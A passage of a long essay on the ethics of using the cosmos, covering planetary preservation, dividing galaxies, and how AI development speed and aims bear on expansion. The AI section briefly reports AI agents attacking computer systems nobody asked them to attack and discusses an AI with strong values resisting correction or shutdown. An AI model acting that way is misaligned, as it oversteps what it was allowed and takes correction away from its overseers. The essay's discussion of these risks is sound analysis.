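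Others go further. According to Likavčan's *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?* (2025), Woodruff Sullivan would forbid any physical or biological harm to a planet, partly because people learn more by watching nature's experiments than by running irreversible ones of their own. Lindquist (2022) argues that Mars has moral status because it is irreplaceable and no outside purpose governs it. Making it habitable would then be wrong without a strong enough reason.

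The philosopher Tony Milligan takes a less theoretical approach. In *Scratching the Surface* (2013), he discusses mining the Moon for helium-3, a possible fusion fuel. He considers damage to the Moon a harder ethical problem than depletion of the fuel, and argues that people have reasons to protect the Moon even though nothing lives there. According to the review *‘Nobody Owns the Moon’ by Tony Milligan*, he relies in that later book on many ordinary moral ideas, such as humility, gratitude and beauty, and offers no simple formula.

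A welfarist will reply that barren rock contains nothing that feels pain or wants anything, so nobody is worse off if a machine grinds it up. Rolston agrees that nothing out there wants anything, but he argues that the storms and eruptions that excite people were there long before anyone saw them, and that nature's creativity is the source of all other value.

This shows that the storms exist without us, but not that they are valuable without us. A source of value also needn't be valuable in itself. Every musician is made of atoms from old stars and dust clouds, but that doesn't give us a reason to protect dust clouds for their own sake.

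Still, many people would think it wrong for the last person alive to blow up Saturn's rings for fun. A welfarist can say that these people are condemning her character. To test this, suppose a stray moon is about to wreck the rings and she could save them by pressing a button. Anyone who thinks she ought to press it, even though nobody will ever see the rings again, thinks the rings matter in themselves. But a reason to press a button may be far too weak to justify leaving billions of galaxies empty if people could create good lives there.

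Baum and Owe think that improving most of the cosmos would be worth more than preserving it. They find it almost unthinkable that turning Earth into a dead planet could be good, and they think turning dead planets into Earths would clearly be good. But one can agree about Earth and still doubt the claim about dead planets, because leaving Mars dead wouldn't wrong anyone, as killing everything on Earth would, and a copy of Earth might contain a lot of suffering.

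Rolston's tests don't support leaving the whole cosmos alone either. A great many of the planets around 10^22 stars will be much alike, and people could protect the most remarkable millionth of the planets and still use almost everything else. Likavčan argues that conservation is itself a form of construction, and so prefers practical rules to absolute bans. He has a point, because keeping the cosmos untouched would require somebody to stop everyone else from settling it, perhaps with Armstrong and Sandberg's police probes.

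### Why stop at one eighth?

People who see no value in rock might still limit how much of it they use, for the sake of later generations. *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* (Elvis and Milligan, 2019) proposes that humanity use at most one eighth of the solar system's exploitable materials while its economy is growing exponentially. Those materials exclude the Sun, and perhaps Jupiter, if its gravity makes mining impractical. People could visit and study the other seven eighths but not mine them. The limit applies to the total, so miners could use up one asteroid and spare another.

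The reason for choosing an eighth is that exponential growth gives little warning before it reaches a limit. If use grows by a fraction g each year, it doubles every

D = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g) years.

Once people have used an eighth of the materials, three doublings of that amount will exhaust the supply.

| Annual growth | Doubling time | Growth over a century | Time from one eighth to exhaustion |
|---|---|---|---|
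| 2% | 35 years | 7-fold | 105 years |
| 3.5% | 20 years | 31-fold | 60 years |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 13,780-fold | 22 years |

Elvis and Milligan use 3.5% annual growth as their main example, because iron use has grown at about that rate since the early Industrial Revolution. An eighth of the iron in the asteroid belt is more than a million times Earth's known reserves. But a million is only about 20 doublings, so they expect a space economy growing at this rate to reach that one-eighth limit in about 400 years. It would then have 60 years to stop needing new materials. The Kuiper Belt, a region of icy bodies beyond Neptune, may hold ten times as much material as the asteroid belt, but using it would postpone exhaustion by only about 60 years.

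Elvis and Milligan reject a limit of a sixteenth or less because errors in the estimated growth rate would add up over more doublings, and because people might dismiss the warning as a false alarm. The first reason is weak, since the limit depends on how much people have used, which they can measure without a forecast. The choice of three doublings is a judgment about how long an economy needs to change course. Elvis and Milligan accept that others may choose differently, but think an economy needs at least two.

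Sixty years might be enough time to stop an economy run by people, but self-copying machines would be much harder to stop in time. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan to dismantle Mercury, the number of collectors doubles every six or seven months, so three doublings would take about 20 months.

The argument doesn't extend to other galaxies. Settlers who spread at a steady speed fill a sphere, which reaches an eighth of its final volume at half its final radius. So after using an eighth of the territory, they would need as long again to reach the edge, which could take billions of years. Elvis and Milligan would also drop the rule if growth were no longer exponential, and growth limited by the speed of a spreading frontier is not exponential.

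### Keeping Earth and transforming the rest

Someone who wants as much value as possible may see no reason to spare anything, including Earth. Baum and Owe compare this view to the idea that turning a desert into a forest is better than preserving it. They have some sympathy for the view, but prefer a compromise they call the Earth-Cosmos Binary. Humans and other existing life would keep Earth and its surroundings, and the rest of the accessible cosmos would become whatever has the most value.

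The first of the proposal's three variables is the boundary of the reserve, which could be as small as the Earth and its vicinity or as large as the Milky Way. In 2014, Bostrom suggested sparing the Milky Way. People who value resources linearly would then give up only about one 20-billionth of what they could have.

But the probes would probably have to launch from inside the reserve. Armstrong and Sandberg's six-hour launch requires the Sun's entire output, which conflicts with preserving the solar system. A swarm a thousandth of the size would capture only a thousandth of the sunlight and could launch the same fleet in 250 days.

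The planners also have to choose what to optimise outside the reserve. They could fill the whole region with one thing, such as hedonium, or pursue a mixture of aims. Baum and Owe suggest that factions could divide the region, with each optimising its own part. They would also set aside areas with alien life and other places worth preserving.

Baum and Owe imagine life on a preserved Earth going on much as it does now, perhaps with some large improvements. People would still have to settle familiar disputes, such as whether to relieve the suffering of wild animals.

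The compromise is attractive mainly because neither side gives up much. It might also prevent a war between people who want to build a superior successor and people who fear being replaced by one. It offers some protection against mistakes too, since Earth would still have its people and forests if an AI misunderstood an instruction to maximise happiness and covered the galaxies with smiley faces. But that protection depends on the AI respecting the boundary, which it might also misunderstand.

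Baum and Owe also consider whether existing life and its superior successors should live together, since each might benefit from the other. They are sceptical, because Earth would then no longer be preserved. Another objection is that if the cosmos could contain infinite value, adding or subtracting Earth might not change the total. They leave this unresolved, but it applies to any theory that adds up value across an infinite future and gives no particular reason to prefer a different plan.

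The compromise gives less to people who want life from Earth to spread. Baum and Owe concede that such life might not exist outside the reserve. Someone who shares Owe's wish for many living worlds would have to obtain part of the outer region for those worlds.

### How moral trade works

In a moral trade, each party gives up something that matters less to it for something that matters more. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives the example of Annie, who cares a lot about recycling, and Bob, who cares a lot about littering. If Bob starts recycling and Annie stops littering, both think the world has improved.

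The same thing could happen with galaxies. Suppose Ann cares mostly about Earth and the Milky Way. Controlling the Milky Way would give her 99% of what she wants, and the other 20 billion galaxies together would give her the remaining 1%. Ben values every galaxy equally and wants to fill them all with happy minds. If a coin toss decides who gets each galaxy, each of them can expect to get 50% of what they want. If they agree that Ann will have the Milky Way and Ben everything else, Ann gets 99% of what she wants, and Ben gets all but about one 20-billionth.

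This can work even if one party starts with almost nothing. If Ann owned every galaxy and gave Ben all but one, she would lose only 1% of what she wants. Ben could get them by offering her anything she valued more than that 1%, such as a cure for a disease on Earth.

Sometimes the parties can share the same resources. Forethought imagines people who care only about bliss and people who care mostly about wisdom agreeing to create beings who have both. If such beings are 80% as good as the ideal by each group's standards, both groups get 80% of what they want, instead of the 50% they would get by dividing the galaxies equally.

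### When there is no good bargain

Trade achieves much less when both parties value resources linearly and want incompatible things. If Ben wants to fill every galaxy with one kind of mind and Cara with another, and neither values the other's minds, every galaxy Ben gains is a loss to Cara, and their shares of what they want always add up to 100%. People with similar values can have even less to trade. Two people who want to devote the galaxies to worshipping different gods may have less to trade with each other than either has with an environmentalist.

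This may become more common as people get richer. People who already have every ordinary comfort may start wanting things they can always use more of, such as copies of themselves or galaxies to collect. Forethought roughly guesses that for every altruist, there would be about ten people with nearly linear wants of some kind. The timing of an agreement could therefore matter a lot. Before they are rich, many people might settle for a comfortable life and leave the distant galaxies to others, but once they are rich they might want the galaxies too.

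Threats could do even more damage. If Ben cares about animals, someone who doesn't could threaten to torture large numbers of them unless Ben gives up some galaxies. If people use 1% of all resources to carry out threats, and each unit used this way does 100 times as much harm as a unit used otherwise does good, the harm slightly outweighs the good. Even if nobody carries out a threat, extortionists may take most of what decent people have, because decent people are less willing to make threats themselves. Forethought thinks preventing such threats is worth large sacrifices, but isn't sure that everyone would accept a legal system that could do it.

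A party with all the power also has no need to bargain. A dictator might give Ann the Milky Way out of kindness, but she would have nothing to trade for it. A majority can similarly shut out a minority by banning things that the majority doesn't value but the minority values highly.

Dividing the cosmos also fails to satisfy people who care about what happens in everyone else's part. If Dora thinks any settlement is an evil, giving her a galaxy to keep empty doesn't make up for the billions that others fill. What she can get by bargaining depends on what would happen without an agreement. If refusing a bargain would prevent settlement, she would refuse any that allowed it. If settlement will happen anyway, she has a reason to negotiate, as Tomasik advises, and might persuade the settlers to leave half the galaxies alone.

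### Who gets which galaxies?

Treaty law forbids countries to claim territory in space, but it provides no system for dividing galaxies among people with different values. Four simple systems would treat minorities very differently. To compare them, suppose one person in a million, or 8,000 people out of eight billion, holds a particular moral view. They are no richer than average, and they need galaxies of their own to get what they want.

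| System | What the 8,000 would get | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | Probably nothing, unless they have their own probes | A wasteful race that the most aggressive settlers win |
| Equal shares | About 20,000 galaxies, or 2.5 each | Poor people sell their shares for very little |
| Auction | As much as they can afford | The richest bidders take nearly everything |
| Shares held in trust | Whatever the trustees decide | The trustees ignore them or seize the shares |

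A first-come, first-served rule rewards speed, so people who stop to think about what is valuable tend to lose. The rule is particularly bad for anyone who wants to leave galaxies empty, since they would have to reach those galaxies first and then guard them.

Equal shares give a small group something to bargain with, and its members could trade for the galaxies that matter most to them. But someone who can't afford a doctor might sell 2.5 galaxies for the price of a house. Rules would have to stop people from copying digital minds to claim more shares. Animals and future people would get nothing unless someone represented them.

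An auction favours people who are rich and want galaxies badly. In an auction today, most people would presumably bid little for galaxies they will never see, so a small group that cared could buy billions of them cheaply. Forethought notes that few people now care about what happens on a cosmic scale, and that altruists are unusually likely to, so an early auction might turn out well. But it would bind later generations to the choices of whoever had money at the time. A later auction might favour rich people with selfish desires. Forethought estimates that billionaires now give away about $50 billion a year, around 6% of what their wealth could earn, so great wealth may not make people much more generous.

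A trust could hold the galaxies until people understood more about what is valuable. Waiting would put very few galaxies out of reach. Unlike the other systems, a trust could also protect values that nobody holds yet. But the trustees would have enormous power, and if they decided by majority vote, the 8,000 might get nothing.

Whatever the system, the founders could set aside a small part for groups that are easy to satisfy, as Forethought recommends. Giving a thousand such groups a galaxy each would use only one 20-millionth of the total. But extra galaxies wouldn't help people who want the same place. Many groups will care most about Earth, and someone who wants a valley to stay wild can't share it with someone who wants to farm it.

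Giving each owner separate galaxies would also not protect those who lived in them. To stop an owner from creating minds and torturing them, the other owners would need a rule that applied everywhere and a way to enforce it, such as Forethought's nightwatchmen. The 8,000 might accept such a rule if it banned only torture. If it also banned whatever the majority found distasteful, they could own 20,000 galaxies and still be unable to use them as they wished.

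## What the choice implies for AI development

At the present pace of space travel, nobody alive today would have to decide who gets which galaxy or what to build there. Advanced AI could change that by making expansion possible within decades. It could also determine the purpose of expansion, because the machines that go will pursue someone's aims or their own.

### Why AI might decide the matter

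The argument for this has five steps:

1. AI systems become able to do most AI research.
2. Each generation of AI then helps to build a better one, and progress speeds up sharply. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion.
3. The resulting AI speeds up the rest of science and engineering, so self-copying probes and Dyson swarms arrive within decades.
4. Whoever controls the AI decides what these machines build. If nobody controls it, the AI decides.
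5. Software can keep the same aims indefinitely, so the first choice may also be the last.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the intelligence explosion*, argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a much shorter time. They list races to grab resources beyond Earth among the likely results, and they don't think people can leave all such problems to later AI systems. MacAskill told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that he takes seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years. This acceleration may already have begun. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it is getting better at building its successors. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, so he is well placed to know but has a stake in the subject.

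Sceptics reply that this is a chain of conjectures. If each step has a 70% chance of holding given the earlier ones, the whole chain has a 17% chance of holding. At 50% a step, it has about a 3% chance. There is much less evidence for the later steps than for the earlier ones, since AI systems already help with AI research but nobody has built a self-copying probe. MacAskill concedes that one might reasonably worry about being led astray by such abstract arguments, and says he does too.

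Still, 3% isn't negligible when the decision might be permanent, and AI could matter even if only some steps in the chain occur. An AI that wiped out humanity would end any hope of expansion even if it never managed to leave Earth itself.

### What an extra year or two would cost

Amodei wants AI companies to slow down. His reasons, which don't concern expansion into space, include the speed of recent progress and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He thinks a slowdown would have been pointless in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weak models of the time. But he thinks companies could greatly reduce the risk if they now gained "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical capabilities and used that time for alignment research, which tries to make AI pursue the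 aims people intend.

On the total view, whether to delay AI by two years is an easy decision. Each year of delay loses about three parts in 10 billion of the future's value, so two years lose about six. If the delay cuts the chance that AI ruins the future from 10% to 9%, the expected value of the future rises by about 1.1%, more than 18 million times the loss.

The risk of some other catastrophe during a delay matters more. If that risk is 0.1% a year, a two-year delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by at least about 0.2 percentage points. That is a small reduction to expect from two years of research, provided that the companies do the research and nobody more reckless overtakes them.

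Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He proposes laws that would require testing, independent evaluators inside the companies, and speed limits on AI that improves itself. As a small first step, Anthropic has promised not to use each new frontier model for research on improving AI until 14 days after training. Häggström (2026), who quotes this promise in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers it hopelessly inadequate.

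In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project says that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is far shorter than that, so he thinks it would probably also take an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate one. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume development, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead.

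The cosmic value lost to delay is negligible whether the delay lasts 14 days or 20 years, so it can't settle this dispute. Someone who holds the total view should ask how quickly safety research can progress and what rivals would do during the delay.

### Why people alive now might want speed

In the last part of *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom argues that the person-affecting view gives no reason to hurry towards settling the stars if nobody alive today could live to see it. But he thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance that someone will below about 1%, because researchers might find a way to halt ageing within our lifetimes. A two-year delay would matter much more to someone who is 80 than to someone younger.

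It is less clear how much people now alive would gain. Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than many people with far less money. Bostrom replies that advanced technology might turn resources into longer lives and greater mental powers, which needn't lose their appeal as quickly as a third house. A person-affecting utilitarian, unlike a total utilitarian, therefore has to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk that people die of old age while waiting for the technology.

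More than twenty years later, Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) turned this into a model. Superintelligence roughly means AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, though the paper doesn't depend on an exact definition. Bostrom compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since about 170,000 people already die every day.

The simplest version offers a choice between launching now and never launching. People today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, they could expect about 1,400. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

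(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. Nearly all of this tolerance for risk comes from the 1,400 years. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would fall to a third.

A better version allows for waiting while safety research reduces the risk. Let p be the risk today and r the rate at which it falls. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate now (1/40) and m₁ the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). The wait that gives the longest life expectancy is

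t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time to launch is immediately.

Suppose the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year cuts it by two percentage points. But about 2.5% of people die during that year, and each loses an 80% chance of a very long life, a loss of about two percentage points across the population. The gain and loss are nearly equal from the start, so the best wait is only eight months.

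The total view gives a very different answer in the same situation. A planner who cares about all future lives should wait until another year of research would remove no more risk than the year of waiting adds. The table assumes a starting risk of 20% and treats a failed launch as the loss of everything.

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Best wait for people alive now | Best wait on the total view, with a 0.1% yearly risk from other causes | Best wait on the total view, with no other risks |
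|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 79 years | About 1,560 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 29 years | About 170 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 7 years | 29 years |

If safety research can halve the risk every year, both views support waiting Amodei's extra year or two. They conflict most when research is slow, because people alive today would gain little from waiting, while later generations would still gain a lot.

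Bostrom advises developing an AI system quickly and then pausing before launch ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). He expects a burst of progress once researchers have the finished system to study, followed by diminishing returns. In one of his scenarios, the system is five years away. The risk falls by 5% a year until the system is finished, at a rate of 70% a year for the next few months, by 25% over the following year, and slowly after that. The best pause before launch is about nine months if the risk starts at 20%, and a little over two years if it starts at 80%.

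The best launch date is sensitive to the model's assumptions. If the risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year, launching at once is best in the basic model. Discounting future years by 3% makes it best to wait 29 years, and also assuming that life after the launch would be twice as good makes it best to launch at once again. Bostrom tells readers in a note before the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* not to fixate on the figures, and says that anyone choosing the best date overall would have to consider factors he leaves out.

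The surgery comparison also overlooks consent. A patient decides whether to risk her own life, but a company that launched superintelligence would be risking everyone's. Another problem is that life expectancy is an average. Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk could also stand for the share of humanity that dies. A launch that was certain to kill 90% of people and gave the rest 1,400 years each would be mass murder, even though it would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 140.

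Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch than other people do. Giving their interests extra weight would favour an earlier date, although many old people would accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake.

He lists many ways a pause could backfire. Work might move into secret or military programmes. Computer hardware might keep improving, so that AI advances explosively once the pause ends. A temporary ban might become permanent, or enforcing it might require a state with frightening powers. He prefers a pause in which the leading developer gives up some of its lead, because this ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he puts present leads at a few months, which doesn't allow for much of a pause.

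Even someone persuaded by all of this has little reason to hurry into space. The 1,400 years come from medicine, and people could have them without leaving Earth. Society could therefore develop AI fairly quickly for the sake of people alive today and still leave other galaxies alone for centuries.

### Survival or quality?

Speed is only one of the things people could try to change about AI. They could also work on making sure that humanity survives its arrival, or on making the surviving world as good as possible. In *Introducing Better Futures*, the essay that opens his 2025 series, MacAskill compares the two with a simple formula:

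value of the future = chance of survival × value if we survive.

MacAskill supposes that the chance of survival is 80%, where failing to survive includes permanent defeat by AI as well as extinction. He also supposes that a surviving future would achieve, on average, 10% of the value of the best feasible one. He says both figures are close to his own views. The expected value is then 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, or 8% of the value of the best feasible future.

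Removing every threat to survival would add 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which is 36 times as much. Raising the quality of surviving futures from 10% to just 12.5% would be worth as much as eliminating all risk to survival. (The two gains add up to 0.74, but the future falls short of the best by 0.92. Getting the other 0.18 requires solving both problems.)

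The ratio compares complete solutions, which nobody has. If a research programme could remove one hundredth of the risk to survival, the same money spent on quality would do as much good by removing about one 3,600th of the shortfall. Even that may be hard, because hardly anyone knows how to make a civilisation wiser in a way that lasts, while people know roughly how to test an AI for dangerous behaviour. MacAskill considers this the strongest argument against his position, and claims only that the two kinds of work are of roughly similar priority.

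The 10% is also an average, which may include terrible futures. Suppose that, if humanity survives, there is an 80% chance of a future worth 0.3 and a 20% chance of one worth −0.7. The average is still 0.1. Replacing the bad futures with empty ones would add 0.11 to the expected value, more than five times as much as removing every threat to survival. If the average were negative, the formula would imply that survival did harm. MacAskill takes such risks seriously, and would give suffering perhaps four to ten times as much weight as happiness, but he tentatively expects to do more good by improving good futures.

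Someone who thinks value has a ceiling may reject the assumption that surviving futures achieve only 10% of the possible value. If a peaceful and happy civilisation would achieve 80%, removing all risk to survival and perfecting the surviving futures would each add 0.16, and the ratio of the gain from quality to the gain from survival would fall from 36 to 1. At 90%, survival would matter more than twice as much as quality. The case for putting quality first therefore depends on the earlier argument that most futures people would call wonderful fall far short of the best.

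### What should AI aim for?

If developers could give AI any aims they liked, they could have it pursue one theory of value, do what its users want, or help people keep their choices open.

Pursuing one theory would achieve the most if the theory were right. But suppose a developer is 30% confident that only pleasure matters, and that hedonium would be worthless on every other theory. If acting on the right theory scores 1, filling the universe with hedonium has an expected score of 0.3, while a slower process with a 50% chance of finding the right theory and acting on it scores 0.5. Committing now makes sense only for someone who trusts their present opinion more than they trust the people who would take part in that process, as some people do, possibly including some who run AI companies.

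AI that does what its users want avoids imposing a philosophy on them, but it gives the most power to whoever controls the most computers. It might help a president stage a coup. MacAskill also thinks that a leader surrounded by obedient AI advisers would be like one surrounded by cronies. He would rather have AI with some moral character, which would push back gently when its user was about to do something selfish or cruel. Good values would also matter if people lost control of AI. A machine that cared a little about humans might let them keep Earth while it took the resources beyond the solar system.

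An AI with strong values may resist correction, which is dangerous if its makers got those values slightly wrong. MacAskill therefore wants developers to work on good values as well as on corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. These aims are in tension, because an AI that lets its owner change anything will also let a bad owner remove its good values.

The third approach would use AI to reach what MacAskill calls viatopia, a state from which people could find out what is best. Existential risk would be very low, people with many different moral views could flourish, many futures would still be possible, and society would make its major decisions thoughtfully. An essay for Forethought describes viatopia as a waystation. Someone can aim for it without knowing what the best future would look like, much as a student can get a good education before choosing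 a career.

The long reflection is one version of this idea. Humanity would first make itself safe, then take as long as it needed to settle what is valuable, and only then do anything irreversible, such as sending out probes. On the total view, even a thousand-year delay would lose almost none of the future's potential value. The delay needn't be hard on people alive today if they had good medicine.

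### How to keep choices open

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* proposes steps people could take now, though it warns that many may turn out to be mistaken or even harmful. To prevent coups, developers could train AI to obey the law and test it for secret loyalties, and governments could buy military AI from more than one company. Several countries could develop advanced AI together so that no single country becomes dominant.

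Another proposal is to delay the settlement of space. Countries might agree to ban travel beyond the solar system without international approval, except for scientific missions. Because few governments take the prospect of such travel seriously, the ban might meet little resistance. The rules could also take effect only after a trigger, such as an intelligence explosion or the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's. But a space economy that doubled every six months would grow from 1% of Earth's present economy to 100% in little more than three years, so governments would have to agree on the rules well in advance.

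Forethought would also put expiry dates on major laws and institutions. Thomas Jefferson thought every law should lapse after 19 years, because the Earth belongs to the living. Intelsat, the first global satellite communications network, began with interim agreements, and its founding countries started to negotiate permanent ones five years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

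Countries could also slow the intelligence explosion. Each would be tempted to cheat, but Forethought thinks neither American nor Chinese leaders would want an economy that doubled every six months, because they could lose power in the upheaval. It adds that a guaranteed 80% of vast resources is much better than an 80% chance of getting them all. That is true for a government that values extra resources less the more it has, as governments ordinarily do. One that always valued twice the resources twice as much would be indifferent between the two, and might prefer to race.

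### Who decides, and could a pause hold?

The long reflection looks less appealing when we consider how to organise it. If every adult had a vote, the result might depend on which side had more persuasive AI. If a panel of experts decided, whoever chose the panel would have most of the power. Animals and future digital minds couldn't take part. Even an honest process might produce a bad answer, and people who had spent centuries on it might be especially reluctant to reconsider.

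A reader of Forethought's newsletter doubted that there would be enough public will to slow down, or that AI companies and the people they might replace would agree on a plan before irreversible changes began. Longer pauses are also harder to maintain. If there is a 1% chance each year that someone secretly launches a self-copying probe, a pause has a 37% chance of lasting a century and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years.

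A long pause would therefore need very strong enforcement, and AI might be the best enforcer. MacAskill thinks advanced AI could make commitments that bind people indefinitely. But an AI that could stop every unauthorised launch for a thousand years could also keep its owners in power that long. Forethought's nightwatchmen raise the same worry on a larger scale.

Doing nothing wouldn't avoid lock-in either, since the first people to launch would decide for everyone. A pause could also become a permanent refusal without anyone intending it. Bostrom compares delaying superintelligence to a swimmer putting off getting into cold water. Each generation might find a good reason to leave the launch to the next. People could delay the first probes in the same way.

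Expiry dates are a partial answer, because a ban on interstellar launches that lapsed after 20 years unless countries renewed it would be easier to accept than a permanent one. But it would give whoever had become strongest by then a chance to refuse renewal. The ban would be useful only if people spent the 20 years building institutions that could restrain the strongest country or company, as well as developing better philosophy.

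### Advice from each view

The table shows what each main view recommends, assuming that slower AI development would be safer. The last row is for the many people who give weight to more than one view.

| View on value | AI speed | AI aims | When to expand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biocentrism | Slow down if AI endangers life on Earth | Protect living things and don't replace them with machines | After checking for native life, or sooner if all life on Earth is in danger |
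| Total view | Slow down for as long as this lowers total risk, even for decades | Find out which lives produce the most welfare from the resources available | Once expansion is safe and likely to go well; centuries of delay cost little |
| Critical-level view | As on the total view | Create only lives well above the critical level | Once settlers can count on such lives |
| Average and variable-value views | Slow down to protect a future with above-average lives | Make lives excellent before making more of them | No hurry, unless vast populations elsewhere make extra lives count |
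| Strict person-affecting view | Fairly fast, with a short pause before launch; longer if the risk is high and research is reducing it | Give people now alive longer and better lives | Only if they would benefit |
| Bounded view, with a low ceiling on humanity's contribution | Slow down to protect survival | Secure one flourishing civilisation with almost no misery | No hurry; a few star systems may be enough |
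| Suffering-focused views | Slow down if people use the time to prevent suffering | Never create miserable minds, and prevent threats to create them | Preferably never; otherwise late and under strict rules |
| Undecided | Slow down before any irreversible step | Keep choices open and help people reflect | After reflection, under rules that later generations can change |
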